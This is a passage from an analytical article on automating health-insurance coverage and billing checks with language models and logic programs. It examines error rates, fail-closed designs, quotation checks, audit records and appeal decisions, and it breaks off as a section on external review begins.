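correct approvals = f(1 − a) ÷ (2(1 − f))

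The rest of the right answers must be codes that the system correctly called "not covered":

correct denials = a − correct approvals = (2a − f(1 + a)) ÷ (2(1 − f))

If accuracy is 0.87 and F1 is 0.93, correct approvals make up 86.4 percent of all cases and correct denials 0.6 percent, or about 37 of the 5,698 decisions. These shares are very sensitive to rounding. An accuracy of 0.875 and an F1 of 0.925 would look almost the same in print, but correct denials would then make up 10.4 percent of cases, or nearly 600 decisions. At the other end of the rounding range, the system might have made no correct denials.

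Neither score shows how the errors divide between wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. The next table treats 0.87 and 0.93 as exact and shows three ways 1,000 decisions could have turned out. Each has 864 correct approvals, 6 correct denials and 130 errors, so accuracy and F1 are the same in all three.

| Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Codes the plan covers | Share of covered codes refused | Accuracy of always answering "covered" |
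|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 864 | 0% | 86.4% |
| 65 | 65 | 929 | 7.0% | 92.9% |
| 130 | 0 | 994 | 13.1% | 99.4% |

The system refuses no covered services in the first row and about one in eight in the last. An insurer, a patient or a regulator would view these as quite different systems.

The last column compares the system with the program that always answers "covered". They differ only on codes the system marks "not covered". Each correct denial puts the system one ahead and each wrongful denial puts it one behind, so it is more accurate than the program only if more of its denials are right than wrong. If it made 6 correct denials per 1,000 decisions, nearly all of the 130 errors would have to be wrongful approvals for it to be more accurate. If it made 104, the most that rounding allows, it could be well ahead.

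GPT-5-mini's scores narrow the possibilities slightly. The same formula gives it correct denials in 22 percent of cases, though because the scores are rounded, the true figure could be as low as 4 percent. GPT-5-mini answered the same codes on the same plans, so at least 4 percent of the cases should be ones the plans don't cover, and the last row of the table is therefore too extreme. Always answering "covered" could still have been as much as 96 percent accurate, well above the system's 87 percent. The published scores therefore don't establish the rate of wrongful denials or show that the rules do better than approving everything.

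### Weak points in the calculation

The calculation assumes that "covered" is the positive class. Pokharel and colleagues don't state this, but the assumption is probably safe. If "not covered" were the positive class, the system would have correctly refused around 86 percent of the codes and correctly approved about 1 percent. The health plan would then have to exclude most medical procedures, which would be unusual.

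A more serious weakness is that the 0.93 is a mean of seven F1 scores, which can differ from the F1 of all 5,698 decisions taken together. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) introduces a way to check whether any table of outcomes could produce a set of published scores. The basic method, for scores from a single test set, tries every possible table and allows for rounding. The version for averaged scores handles accuracy and three other measures, but not F1.

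The scores for individual plans avoid this problem. On plan 1, the rules had an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.90 over 814 codes. Allowing for rounding, these scores mean that the rules made at least 151 errors and at most 19 correct denials. So on this plan the rules could have beaten the program that always answers "covered" by at most 19 codes, and only if they made no wrongful denials.

It is also unclear how the authors scored a code that matched no rule. They could have counted it as "not covered", or as a wrong answer regardless of whether the plan covered it. If they counted it as wrong when calculating accuracy but left it out of F1, the formula above would not hold.

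Publishing the four counts for each plan would settle these questions. If they aren't published, a score that uses all four would help. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC, which is high only when a system does well on both classes. In the middle row of the table above, F1 is 0.93 but the MCC would be about 0.02, where zero means no better than chance.

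### Which errors raise an alarm

Pokharel and colleagues also found that in 73.5 percent of the errors, a rule matched the code but its logic was wrong. In the other 26.5 percent, no rule matched because GPT-4.1 hadn't written enough rules. If the analysis covers the version with the trained retriever, about 545 errors came from a wrong rule and about 196 from a missing one.

The authors trace the wrong rules mainly to missing attributes. When GPT-4.1 received a long list of attributes, it tended to overlook the ones near the end. This is dangerous because a rule with a missing condition can match codes that the plan excludes. Suppose that a plan covers a type of surgery only for outpatients, and GPT-4.1 leaves `is_outpatient` out of the rule. The rule then marks the inpatient versions "covered" too, and a reviewer sees that all its conditions are satisfied.

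A code that matches no rule is much easier to handle, since the software can detect the missing answer and send the case to a person. The authors propose escalation only when the retriever finds no passage, but an insurer could easily extend it to codes without a matching rule. If reviewers corrected all 196 of those errors, accuracy would rise from 87 percent to about 90. The 545 errors with a wrong rule would remain, affecting almost one decision in ten. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and o3 all exceeded that improved accuracy using the retrieved passages without human help.

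The reviewers' workload is unknown because the paper doesn't report how many codes matched no rule. All of these codes would go to a reviewer, but the 196 cases include only those in which the lack of a rule led to an error. The authors instructed GPT-4.1 to write no rule for procedures that the plan's terms don't mention, so other codes may have matched nothing and still counted as correct.

Some faulty rules also produce the right answer by luck, and an analysis of wrong answers cannot find them. *InsClaimBench* scores the intermediate judgments separately, which gives an idea of how common this can be. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 95.5 percent of individual rules, but in 48 percent of cases it got at least one rule wrong and still reached the correct decision on payment. For the other five models the figure was between 51 and 67 percent. A correct answer with the wrong clause attached is still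 a fault in a system whose main selling point is the explanation it gives a reviewer. The faulty rule can also produce a wrong answer when the insurer reuses it for another code.

An insurer would probably catch more of the rules' errors by comparing their answers with a language model's than by looking for missing rules. It could have GPT-5-mini, or its successor, answer from the same passages, and a person could review each case where the model and the rules disagree. The rules were wrong in 13 percent of cases and GPT-5-mini in 6 percent, so in at least 7 percent the rules were wrong while GPT-5-mini was right. Disagreement would therefore expose at least half of the rules' errors, allowing for rounding, compared with about a quarter for missing rules. Reviewers would see between 7 and 19 percent of the cases, depending on how often both systems are wrong on the same case. Pokharel and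 colleagues had the answers needed to measure this, but they published only the averages.

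## Insurance policies written as logic programs

Optum's rules use only the facts in a procedure code's description, but a computable contract can also take account of a patient's age, test results and earlier treatment. *Why a Logic Programming Approach Works for Automating Insurance Contracts* (Goodenough and Genesereth, 2023) defines a computable contract as one specified in enough detail to give unambiguous answers about whether clearly described circumstances meet its terms. Goodenough and Genesereth, who work with CodeX, Stanford University's center for legal informatics, argue that insurance suits this approach because a policy is largely a list of conditions that trigger payment and exclusions that prevent it. A 1986 paper had already restated the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a logic programming language from the early 1970s.

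CodeX built the Insurance Analyst, a program that checks claims against Cardinal Care, Stanford's student health plan, which Aetna then offered. *Comparative Perspectives on Deploying Computable Contracts* (Ma, Careme and Carlson, 2024) reports that the program contained the plan's general conditions and exclusions and a few complex benefits, such as vaccines and infertility treatment. CodeX presented it to students as a research system. The campus health service worried about being held responsible if students were misinformed.

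CodeX started with a single plan because encoding hundreds would have taken too much human labor. Encodings also need maintenance. Stanford University's *Student Coverage With Care* names a new carrier, Wellfleet, for 2025–26, so someone would have to check the Aetna encoding against Wellfleet's documents before students could rely on it.

The French insurer AXA uses computable contracts commercially. Ma and colleagues report that one AXA subsidiary can check coverage automatically for motor and home assistance products with about 1.5 million claims a year, but they give no error rates.

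### One rule and one claim

A logic program consists of facts and rules, and software answers a question by trying to prove an answer from them. The example below is a shortened rule for accidents, based on a hospital cash policy that CodeX researchers use in experiments. The policy pays if an accident puts a member in the hospital during the policy year, but it excludes skydiving injuries and members aged 80 or over.

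```prolog
covered(Claim) :-
    day(Claim, Day), Day >= 0, Day < 365,
    reason(Claim, accidental_injury),
    \+ excluded(Claim).

excluded(Claim) :- cause(Claim, skydiving).
excluded(Claim) :- age(Claim, Age), Age >= 80.
```

In Prolog, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "it cannot be proved that". Suppose a 40-year-old breaks a leg skydiving on day 100 of the policy. The claim then consists of four facts:

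```prolog
day(claim_1, 100).
reason(claim_1, accidental_injury).
cause(claim_1, skydiving).
age(claim_1, 40).
```

Prolog decides whether the policy covers `claim_1` by checking the conditions in order. Day 100 is within the policy year, and the reason is an accidental injury. Prolog then tries to prove that the claim is excluded, and succeeds because the cause is skydiving. The last condition therefore fails, and the answer is no.

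An insurer that keeps the four facts and that version of the rules can run the program again years later and get the same answer by the same steps. If each rule is labeled with its clause number, a reviewer can trace the denial to the skydiving exclusion in the policy. Changing the cause to a fall at home would change the answer from no to yes.

Missing facts can lead Prolog to a wrong decision. If nobody records the cause, Prolog cannot prove the exclusion and approves the claim, while a missing day makes it refuse the claim. In both cases the insurer gets a plain yes or no, with no sign that a fact was missing. *From Unstructured Policy to Computable Coverage* (Yu, 2026) describes a prior authorization system that avoids this by returning "pending review" when evidence is missing.

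### Can language models write the rules?

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, tested whether language models could take over the encoding. They used the hospital cash policy, a simplified version of one from the insurer Chubb, and nine yes-or-no questions about claims.

In the direct test, each model read the policy and answered the questions. In the unguided test, the model translated the policy into Prolog and then translated each question into a query. In the guided test, the model also received an expert's list of the facts that every claim would contain, and the questions were already in Prolog. The researchers ran the first two tests ten times per model and had each model in the guided test write five programs.

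| Model | Direct answers | Unguided rules | Guided rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (o1 in the guided test) | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 73% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 56% | not tested |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 50% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | 41% | not tested |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | 100% |

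Writing rules without guidance made six of the seven models less accurate. Even these scores overstate how well the code worked, because it often failed to run and the researchers then worked out its answers by hand. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2024) ran the code as written in an earlier test with almost the same questions, reported in *Equitable Access to Justice*. GPT-4o averaged 2.4 correct answers out of nine, with none in four of the ten trials because of syntax errors, while o1-preview averaged 7.5.

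Guidance seems to have raised GPT-4o's score from 60 to 100 percent, but the guided test was also easier. The five models that scored 78 percent when answering directly all missed the same two questions. One was about a man who punched himself in the face to impress his friends, which the researchers did not count as an accidental injury. The other was about a police officer whose son bit him in the ankle. The policy covers the bite because it had nothing to do with police work. In the guided test, whoever translated the first question into Prolog had to enter a reason for the hospital stay, so that person, rather than the model, determined whether the punch was an accident.

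Nine questions are also very few. Repeating them ten times shows how consistent a model is, but not how well it would do on other claims.

The researchers then gave four models the harder job of writing rules for two Cardinal Care benefits. The models received the text of each benefit, the list of claim facts and descriptions of helper rules from the Insurance Analyst. Each model again wrote five programs per benefit, and the researchers tested the programs on 20 cases from the Insurance Analyst's public code.

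| Model, with guidance | Advanced reproductive technology | Comprehensive infertility |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 47% |
| o3-mini | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 37% |

No model answered these cases directly from the policy text, so the results don't show whether o1's rules gave better answers than o1 would have given by reading the policy. The cases come from CodeX's own project, so a high score means agreement with CodeX's experts, who may have read the plan differently from Aetna.

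### Typical encoding errors

Some errors were simple coding mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 left a parenthesis open, which made a whole program unusable, and o3-mini used the wrong name for a helper rule. Other errors changed who would get paid. In several unguided trials, DeepSeek-R1 joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so the program would refuse a firefighter's claim only if the firefighter was also at least 80.

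The reproductive technology benefit depends on a hormone test of how well the ovaries are likely to respond. Patients aged 39 or over need a result from the past six months, and the limit on results becomes stricter at 40. The first program by o1 included both rules, but GPT-4o's first program left out the six-month requirement.

That program still depended on CodeX's reading of the plan. For patients aged 40 or over who want to use their own eggs, the plan requires a level below 19 "in all prior tests", but the helper rule that CodeX supplied collects only the tests since the patient turned 40. Suppose a 41-year-old had a result of 25 when she was 38. The clause, read literally, rules her out, but the program ignores that result. CodeX's reading may well be what the insurer meant, but a reviewer who saw only the trace would have no reason to suspect that another reading existed.

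A trace can also accurately record a decision based on a wrong rule. One of o1-preview's programs in *Equitable Access to Justice* requires the reason for the hospital stay to be `sickness` or `accidental_injury`, then checks whether the reason is `skydiving`, `military_service` or another excluded activity. The reason can't be both, so the activity exclusions never apply. If an insurer entered the skydiving claim above as an accidental injury, this program would approve it.

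The program got the skydiving test question right only because o1-preview entered `skydiving` as the reason. Skydiving is neither a sickness nor an injury, so the program denied the claim without applying the exclusion, a fault that a count of correct answers would not reveal.

The models in these experiments are old, so syntax errors are probably less of a problem now. In *Case study* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 easily wrote and tested programs for the first third of a well-known set of Prolog exercises, but had more difficulty proving that the programs had the intended properties.

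*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tax, housing, immigration and airline rules. The models still had difficulty getting the meaning right, and many of their Prolog programs ran but gave wrong answers. On the hardest tax calculations, o3 had the best score, 44 percent.

### The same answer every time

The main argument for encoding a policy as a program is that the insurer interprets the policy once, checks the result and then applies it to every claim. This consistency comes from using the same program each time. Kant and colleagues had the models write a new program in each trial, and the scores of programs written without guidance varied more than those of the models' direct answers.

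Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, tested a health plan that their company, Delos AI, had encoded in its own contract language. The encoded plan decided all 100 synthetic claims correctly, while models that read the full contract for each claim scored between 69 percent (Gemini 3 Pro) and 91 percent (GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort). But the encoded logic had only five possible decision states. Sójka and Kowalczyk also warn that if a model misreads a clause while encoding it, the error repeats in every later case until someone corrects it.

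Real claims arrive as free text, often with gaps and mistakes. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, used 600 such claims and policies of 20 to 50 pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each policy into formal logic, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the facts from each claim, and a theorem prover decided the claim. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash also decided the claims directly, with reasoning switched on.

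| Claims | Encoded policy | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel (130) | 73% | 66% |
| Electronics (240) | 74% | 73% |
| Dental (230) | 89% | 92% |

Automatic encoding alone was 7 points ahead on travel claims, about level on electronics and slightly behind on dental. Peer and Stabinger then compared each travel clause with its encoded version, without looking at the test claims. They added missing clauses and facts and tightened vague definitions. Accuracy rose from 73 to 87 percent, with each kind of correction contributing almost 5 points. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering directly, got 77 percent. This result is the best evidence here for encoding insurance policies, but it depends on people checking the rules.

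Models can also get better at answering directly, without anyone first encoding the law. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) lets models search the rules with software tools instead of reading everything at once. GPT-5.2's score on hard tax calculations rose from 30 to 60 percent. However, several weaker models got worse, and this method produces no fixed set of rules to check in advance.

### Words that resist encoding

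A program can compare an age with 80, but it cannot determine what an insurer should pay for from the word "reasonable". Yu argues that terms such as "medically necessary" and "reasonable" preserve the insurer's discretion and depend on knowledge that reviewers gain from experience. Sójka and Kowalczyk acknowledge that their contract language cannot express standards such as "reasonable care".

An encoder can get around this by treating medical necessity as a fact that someone enters, such as `medically_necessary(claim_1, yes)`. The program will then run and replay perfectly, but its trace stops at that fact, because a person or a language model made the judgment before entering "yes".

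In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 encoded several sets of rules as logic programs, and smaller models extracted the facts of each case. For airline baggage fees, which depend on facts such as weight and ticket class, encoding raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 38 to 100 percent. When models judged whether workplace situations were safe under a personnel policy, they scored 93 to 97 percent with encoded rules and 95 to 96 percent when answering directly. Encoding gave no consistent advantage there because the models still had to make the judgment while extracting the facts.

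Goodenough and Carlson (2024), in *Words or code first?*, argue for writing rules as code from the outset instead of translating an existing document. This would avoid many translation errors, but an insurer that wanted to keep its discretion could still write code that leaves medical necessity for a person to decide.

### Fixed rules or models of expert judgment

Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023) propose training neural networks on the consensus of expert panels. Doctors would send every insurer the same standard summary of the patient's record, along with the progress note, instead of answering each insurer's separate questions. The network could then take account of details that a rule's author had not anticipated. Lenert and colleagues also object that a rule can be visible without explaining why a decision is fair or citing the evidence behind it.

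They propose making such a network accountable through public certification on cases that national clinical leaders have judged, explanations of its decisions, human oversight and appeals. They warn that biased training data could entrench existing inequities and call for regular checks.

Yu cites Lenert and colleagues' proposal but argues for rules that people can inspect. Language models that decide directly from a policy can give different answers on repeated runs, overlook conditions in subordinate clauses, and treat missing evidence as evidence that a condition is unmet. Inconsistent answers are less of a concern with the proposal, since a trained network can be set up to give the same output for the same input, but the network is still hard to inspect. A reviewer can read a rule and notice that its skydiving exclusion never applies, whereas a fault in a network may stay hidden until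 a test case exposes it.

The two sides also disagree about what the decision should be based on. Yu compares two illustrative policies for the same back operation, one requiring 12 weeks of conservative treatment first and the other six months. A programmer can encode the difference by changing one number. A network trained on a single panel's view of good care would tend to treat similar patients alike, whichever policy they had. Lenert and colleagues would see that as an advantage, but an insurer would still have to reconcile the network's answer with the contract and give a specific reason for any denial.

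Rules are the better choice for age limits, waiting periods and listed exclusions, where people can compare the code with the text. Expert panels address the right question for medical necessity, but Lenert and colleagues' proposal is untested, and a rule can only record someone else's answer. Peer and Stabinger's system is a practical way to combine rules with human judgment because it can send a claim to a person whenever the proof relies on a chosen fact, such as a serious injury. An insurer could do the same for every claim whose approval or denial depends on medical necessity.

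## A billing checker that must quote its evidence

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also combines fixed rules with a language model. The program accepts the model's judgment that a medical record supports or contradicts a billed service only if the model quotes the record word for word.

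The program takes the codes that a doctor has billed and checks whether the fee schedule allows them and whether the doctor's notes describe the services. It doesn't check plan coverage, so a bill can pass both checks even if the patient's plan excludes the service. The design is still useful for coverage decisions, which also involve a rulebook that changes over time, limits that software can check by counting, and criteria that someone has to compare with free text.

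The researchers at Aschaffenburg University of Applied Sciences wrote a synthetic catalog modeled on the GOÄ, the German fee schedule for private medical treatment. It has 14 codes for services such as consultations, injections and ultrasound scans. Each entry gives a description, a maximum quantity, any codes that cannot appear on the same bill, and the details the notes must contain. The 2024 and 2025 versions differ only in the limit on blood draws, which rises from two to three.

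### From the bill to an outcome

The program first looks for the catalog version that was valid on the treatment date. If it does not find exactly one, it stops without running the model. The date alone can decide a case. Two of the test bills each claim three blood draws, but the one from October 2025 passes and the one from November 2024 exceeds the limit.

Medicare's rules change more often. CMS's *Quarterly Update to the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI) Procedure-to-Procedure (PTP) Edits* (2026) announces version 32.3 of the list of code pairs that Medicare restricts billing together on the same day. It applies to services from October 1, 2026, so a claim for a September treatment needs the older version even if it is processed in November.

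Next, fixed rules check that every code has a catalog entry, add up the quantity billed for each code, and look for codes that exclude each other. Adding up the quantities catches bills that split a service across several lines. In one test case, a bill lists one wound treatment on one line and two on another, for a total of three when the limit is two.

In this catalog, exceeding a limit always leads to rejection. Medicare is more flexible, according to CMS's *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026). Some of its daily limits are absolute, but others come from clinical benchmarks, and a Medicare contractor may pay for units above those benchmarks if the records show the extra units were necessary. A real rule table would therefore have to mark which limits a reviewer can override.

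For each billed item that has a rule, the model then judges whether the notes support the item under that rule. It receives the notes, the code, the item's quantity, the total quantity billed for that code and the rule's text, and must answer "support", "contradiction" or "missing detail". The total matters when, for example, two lines each bill one blood draw and the notes record exactly one. The catalog allows two draws, but the notes contradict the bill.

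The model must supply at least one quotation for a finding of "support" or "contradiction". The software then searches the notes for each quotation. If none appears there word for word, the software discards the finding and marks the item's assessment as incomplete. A finding of "missing detail" needs no quotation, because the model can't quote something that isn't there. The check therefore doesn't catch cases where the model overlooks a detail in the notes and reports it missing.

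Finally, the software chooses the first of these outcomes that applies to the bill:

1. **Not supported:** the notes contradict an item, or the bill breaks a quantity limit or an exclusion.
2. **Not evaluable:** there is no single valid catalog version, a code has no rule, or the program has no valid assessment of an item.
3. **Insufficient documentation:** the notes lack a required detail.
4. **Supported:** every item and every rule check passed.

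A design like this is fail-closed, so a missing rule, missing evidence or a technical failure cannot produce a positive finding. The idea comes from security engineering, where a system should stay secure when something breaks. By contrast, the Prolog rule for hospital claims approved a skydiving injury if nobody had recorded the cause.

Failing closed mainly protects whoever pays the bill. In prior authorization, a case the software cannot evaluate leaves a patient waiting for care. The insurer would have to send such cases to a person, because a fail-closed system that treated them as denials would wrongly deny care.

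### A code without a rule

In one test case, the notes describe a blood draw and the cleaning and bandaging of a small wound. The bill lists W01, the code for wound care, and I1, which is not in the catalog. The biller probably meant I01, the code for drawing blood from a vein.

The software finds the 2024 catalog, looks up both codes and records that I1 has no rule. The model then checks only W01 and finds that the notes support it. Because a missing rule takes precedence over a supported item, the bill is not evaluable. A reviewer can see that I1 caused the problem and can probably correct it in seconds.

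The researchers also gave each model the whole catalog and let it decide the case in one step. Qwen3:14b correctly marked I1 as having no applicable rule, but still marked the whole bill as supported. Software that derives the outcome from the findings on each item cannot produce that inconsistency.

Using software to check for a missing rule also avoids language models' more general tendency to choose an answer when none of the options is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on choosing the right legal holding from a list. When the list did not contain it, most models still picked one. Among models designed for such choices, the rate of wrong picks in these cases ranged from 30 percent for Jev to 61 percent for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. An exact lookup in a catalog avoids this problem, but a plan document has no table of codes to look up, so the Optum system has to interpret a search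 that returns nothing.

Someone may still have to pay for a treatment that has no code of its own. Germany's actual fee schedule is decades out of date, and doctors have to bill newer treatments under disputed "analogous" codes borrowed from comparable older services, according to the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) guide *Fragen und Antworten zum Entwurf der neuen Gebührenordnung für Ärzte* (2025). A checker like this one could therefore find a rule for the borrowed code and reject the bill because the notes describe a different treatment. The association and private insurers have drafted a replacement fee schedule and were still calling for its prompt adoption in late November 2026, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *PKV und BÄK* (2026).

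### A correct answer without a quotation

In another case, the bill lists an injection and an examination. The notes record the injection but describe the examination as "expressly not performed", so the program should reject the bill. Gemma4:31b correctly answered "contradiction" for the examination but supplied no quotation, so the software discarded the finding and the bill was classed as not evaluable.

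When the researchers removed the required details from the catalog, the same model gave the same answer but this time quoted the sentence, and the program rejected the bill. The order of the fields in the answer form may have contributed to the first failure. The model must fill in its quotations, any missing details, an explanation and its verdict, in that order. In the failed attempt, it left the quotations blank and listed missing details, as if its verdict would be "missing detail", but then answered "contradiction".

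The program retries only after technical failures and malformed responses, so it does not ask again for a quotation. Across all four models, with and without the required details, the quotation check discarded 21 findings, about 3 percent of the 632 item assessments. Of these findings, 19 were correct and two were wrong. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much time the quotations save reviewers, which the researchers did not measure.

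### Results on 36 cases

The test contains 36 short cases in German with 83 billed items. Nine bills should pass, 14 should fail, 10 lack documentation and three cannot be evaluated. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases and reference answers, and two of the researchers then revised them. No independent expert labeled the cases, and they are not a sample of real bills.

Hölter and colleagues tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model went through the cases once under each of three conditions: the full contract (their name for the procedure above), the contract without the required details, and the model deciding everything in one step. A false acceptance is a "supported" result for a bill that should have had another outcome.

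| Model | Correct: full contract | Correct: no required details | Correct: model alone | False acceptances: full contract | False acceptances: no required details | False acceptances: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 31 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 20 | 19 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 31 | 32 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contract reduced the number of cases in which gemma4:31b matched the reference answer from 35 to 28, and the model made no false acceptances either way. Medgemma:27b benefited most from the contract, which cut its false acceptances from 14 to five of the 27 bills that should not have passed.

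Across the four models, the contract produced 111 correct outcomes out of 144, compared with 118 for the models alone. It reduced false acceptances from 16 to 6, and nearly all of that reduction came from medgemma:27b. The contract therefore seems most useful for a model that approves too readily, and it can do harm if the model is already careful. Each model was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary.

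Some of the contract's correct outcomes do not depend on the model. Five bills break a quantity limit or an exclusion and one has no valid catalog version, so the software would get these six right even if the model answered at random. Two more bills contain a code that has no rule, so they can never come out as "supported".

The quotation check explains only part of the contract's errors. The two contract conditions produced 63 wrong outcomes, and the 21 discarded findings can account for at most 21 of them. Most of the rest must come from the models' readings of individual items.

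The required details may have misled the models in some cases. For wound care, the catalog lists the type of wound as "small, superficial, uncomplicated". The reference answers accept wound care in 11 cases, but none of those notes contain all three words. A model that read the list as requiring all three would get all 11 wrong, and four bills that should pass would be marked as lacking documentation. But the models saw the same list when deciding alone, so its wording cannot fully explain why gemma4:31b did worse under the contract.

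The details did help the models identify gaps in the notes. On the 14 items where information was missing, the four models gave 44 correct answers out of 56 with the details and 29 without them. Medgemma:27b got five of the 14 right with the details and none without them.

Deciding in one step was also easier here than it would be in practice, because both versions of the catalog together have only 28 entries and fit in the prompt. The draft of the new German fee schedule has about 5,500 entries. With a rulebook that large, a model might do worse without search, or it might need a search system that introduces its own errors.

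### What a verbatim quotation does not prove

The software checks only that the quoted text appears in the notes, so even a single letter or digit would pass. More plausibly, a model could wrongly find support for the examination that never took place and quote only the words "a symptom-related examination". The quotation would be exact but omit the words "expressly not performed".

A relevant quotation can also support only part of a finding. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions, requiring them to quote medical guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommends the aspirin without mentioning the week. GPT-5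 mini did best, with quotations that fully supported 78 percent of its claims.

The evidence was often available but missing from the quotation. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the same guideline sections, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85 percent. Most of the larger models quoted accurately almost every time, so an insurer using one of them might lose fewer correct findings than were lost in the German test. The insurer would still need to check what the quotations support. It could require a separate quotation for each detail in the rule, which would make unsupported details easier to notice.

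Even a quotation that fully supports a finding does not show that the model relied on it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, although the Ledger passage was still there. About one citation in seven moved this way on two of the three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and about one in eleven on the third.

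A reviewer can still use such a quotation to check an answer, but not to learn how the model reached it. When asked again for a missing quotation, the model may likewise just look for a sentence that fits the answer it has already given. A quotation also cannot establish that the notes are true or that no other page of the record contradicts them.

### Why a case stops and who can resolve it

The program stores a reason whenever it cannot reach a finding. These reasons suggest whom to contact, while a low confidence score would only indicate doubt.

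| Reason | Example | Who could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule for the code | The bill lists I1 instead of I01 | The biller, if it is a typing error; otherwise a coding specialist |
| No single valid rule version | The treatment took place before the first catalog version | The biller, if the date is wrong; otherwise whoever maintains the rules |
| Missing documentation | The notes mention an infusion but not how long it lasted | The doctor who treated the patient |
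| No valid quotation | The model finds a contradiction but quotes nothing | A reviewer who reads the notes |
| Technical failure | The model does not respond in time | Technical staff, who can run the case again; a reviewer if it keeps failing |

Missing documentation has its own outcome, but the other four reasons all lead to "not evaluable". If an insurer sorted cases by outcome alone, a doctor might get a request for more records when the real cause was a server failure. The insurer should therefore route each case by its stored reason.

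A single bill can also have several problems. If the notes contradict one item and the model fails to assess another, the bill's overall outcome is "not supported", because a contradiction takes precedence. An insurer that pays for each service separately would still have to resolve the second item, so it should not close the case based on the overall outcome alone.

### What an audit record must contain

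An auditor who wants to reconstruct a decision needs more than the outcome and a quotation. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that organizations often cannot establish which version of a system was running when something went wrong, or who approved it. Their proposal covers the whole life of a model, from training to the handling of complaints. For a single billing or coverage decision, the record should include:

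- the bill or request as submitted, with the treatment date and quantities
- the exact medical notes that the model received
- the version and text of every rule applied, and the result of each fixed check
- the model's version, prompt and settings, and those of any search system
- the model's original answer, including its quotations and any confidence score
- the quotations that the software accepted or rejected, and the reason for any abstention
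- the version of the software that derived the outcome
- the final outcome, and what a reviewer changed and why
- the time of each step, and who approved the system for use

The model's original answer is important because later steps can change it. Hölter and colleagues' program kept the answer from before the quotation check. Without it, they could not have established that 19 of the 21 discarded findings had been correct, and those cases would have looked like failures to understand the notes.

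The insurer also has to keep the notes as they were when the model read them. If a doctor later corrects them, an auditor may not find a passage that the model quoted exactly. The model may also become unavailable, as GPT-4.1 will when OpenAI shuts it down. An insurer that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy and run it again, but a rerun may not give exactly the same answer, so the insurer should store the original answer in any case.

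Finally, an auditor must be able to detect changes to the record. Ojewale and colleagues propose giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an entry, its contents no longer match its hash, and recalculating that hash breaks the link to the next entry. To protect privacy, the shared log can contain hashes and short summaries, while the medical notes stay in a system with stricter access. An auditor can use the hashes to detect later tampering, but not to check whether an entry was accurate when it was first recorded.

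## Independent appeal decisions as a standard of correctness

In June 2019, a Medicare Advantage insurer refused an MRI for a 69-year-old whose hand was still weak and painful five months after a fall. The insurer's criteria required an inconclusive X-ray first, but Medicare's coverage rules did not. Doctors who reviewed the file for the inspector general of the US health department judged the scan necessary, according to HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). A system trained on the insurer's past decisions would learn to refuse this scan, and a test that compared the system's decisions with the insurer's would count the refusal as correct.

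Expert labels for coverage decisions can come from at least three groups of people, who answer different questions about different cases.

| Source of the label | Question answered | Cases available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's past decisions | Did the request meet the insurer's rules and criteria? | All requests, approved or refused | The insurer's habitual mistakes count as correct |
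| Certified coders reading the plan document | Does the plan cover this procedure code? | Any code and plan | No patient record, so no judgment of medical necessity |
| Independent reviewers of appeals | Should the insurer have refused this patient? | Only denials that someone appealed | No approvals, and an unusual selection of denials |

Coders' labels are a suitable standard for testing a system like Optum's, which looks for the governing clause. But the coders did their labeling for a company with the same parent as UnitedHealthcare, so an outside opinion would be useful wherever a clause is ambiguous. For medical necessity, the independent reviewers' decisions are the best standard, because the reviewers see the patient's records and don't work for the insurer.

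### How external review works

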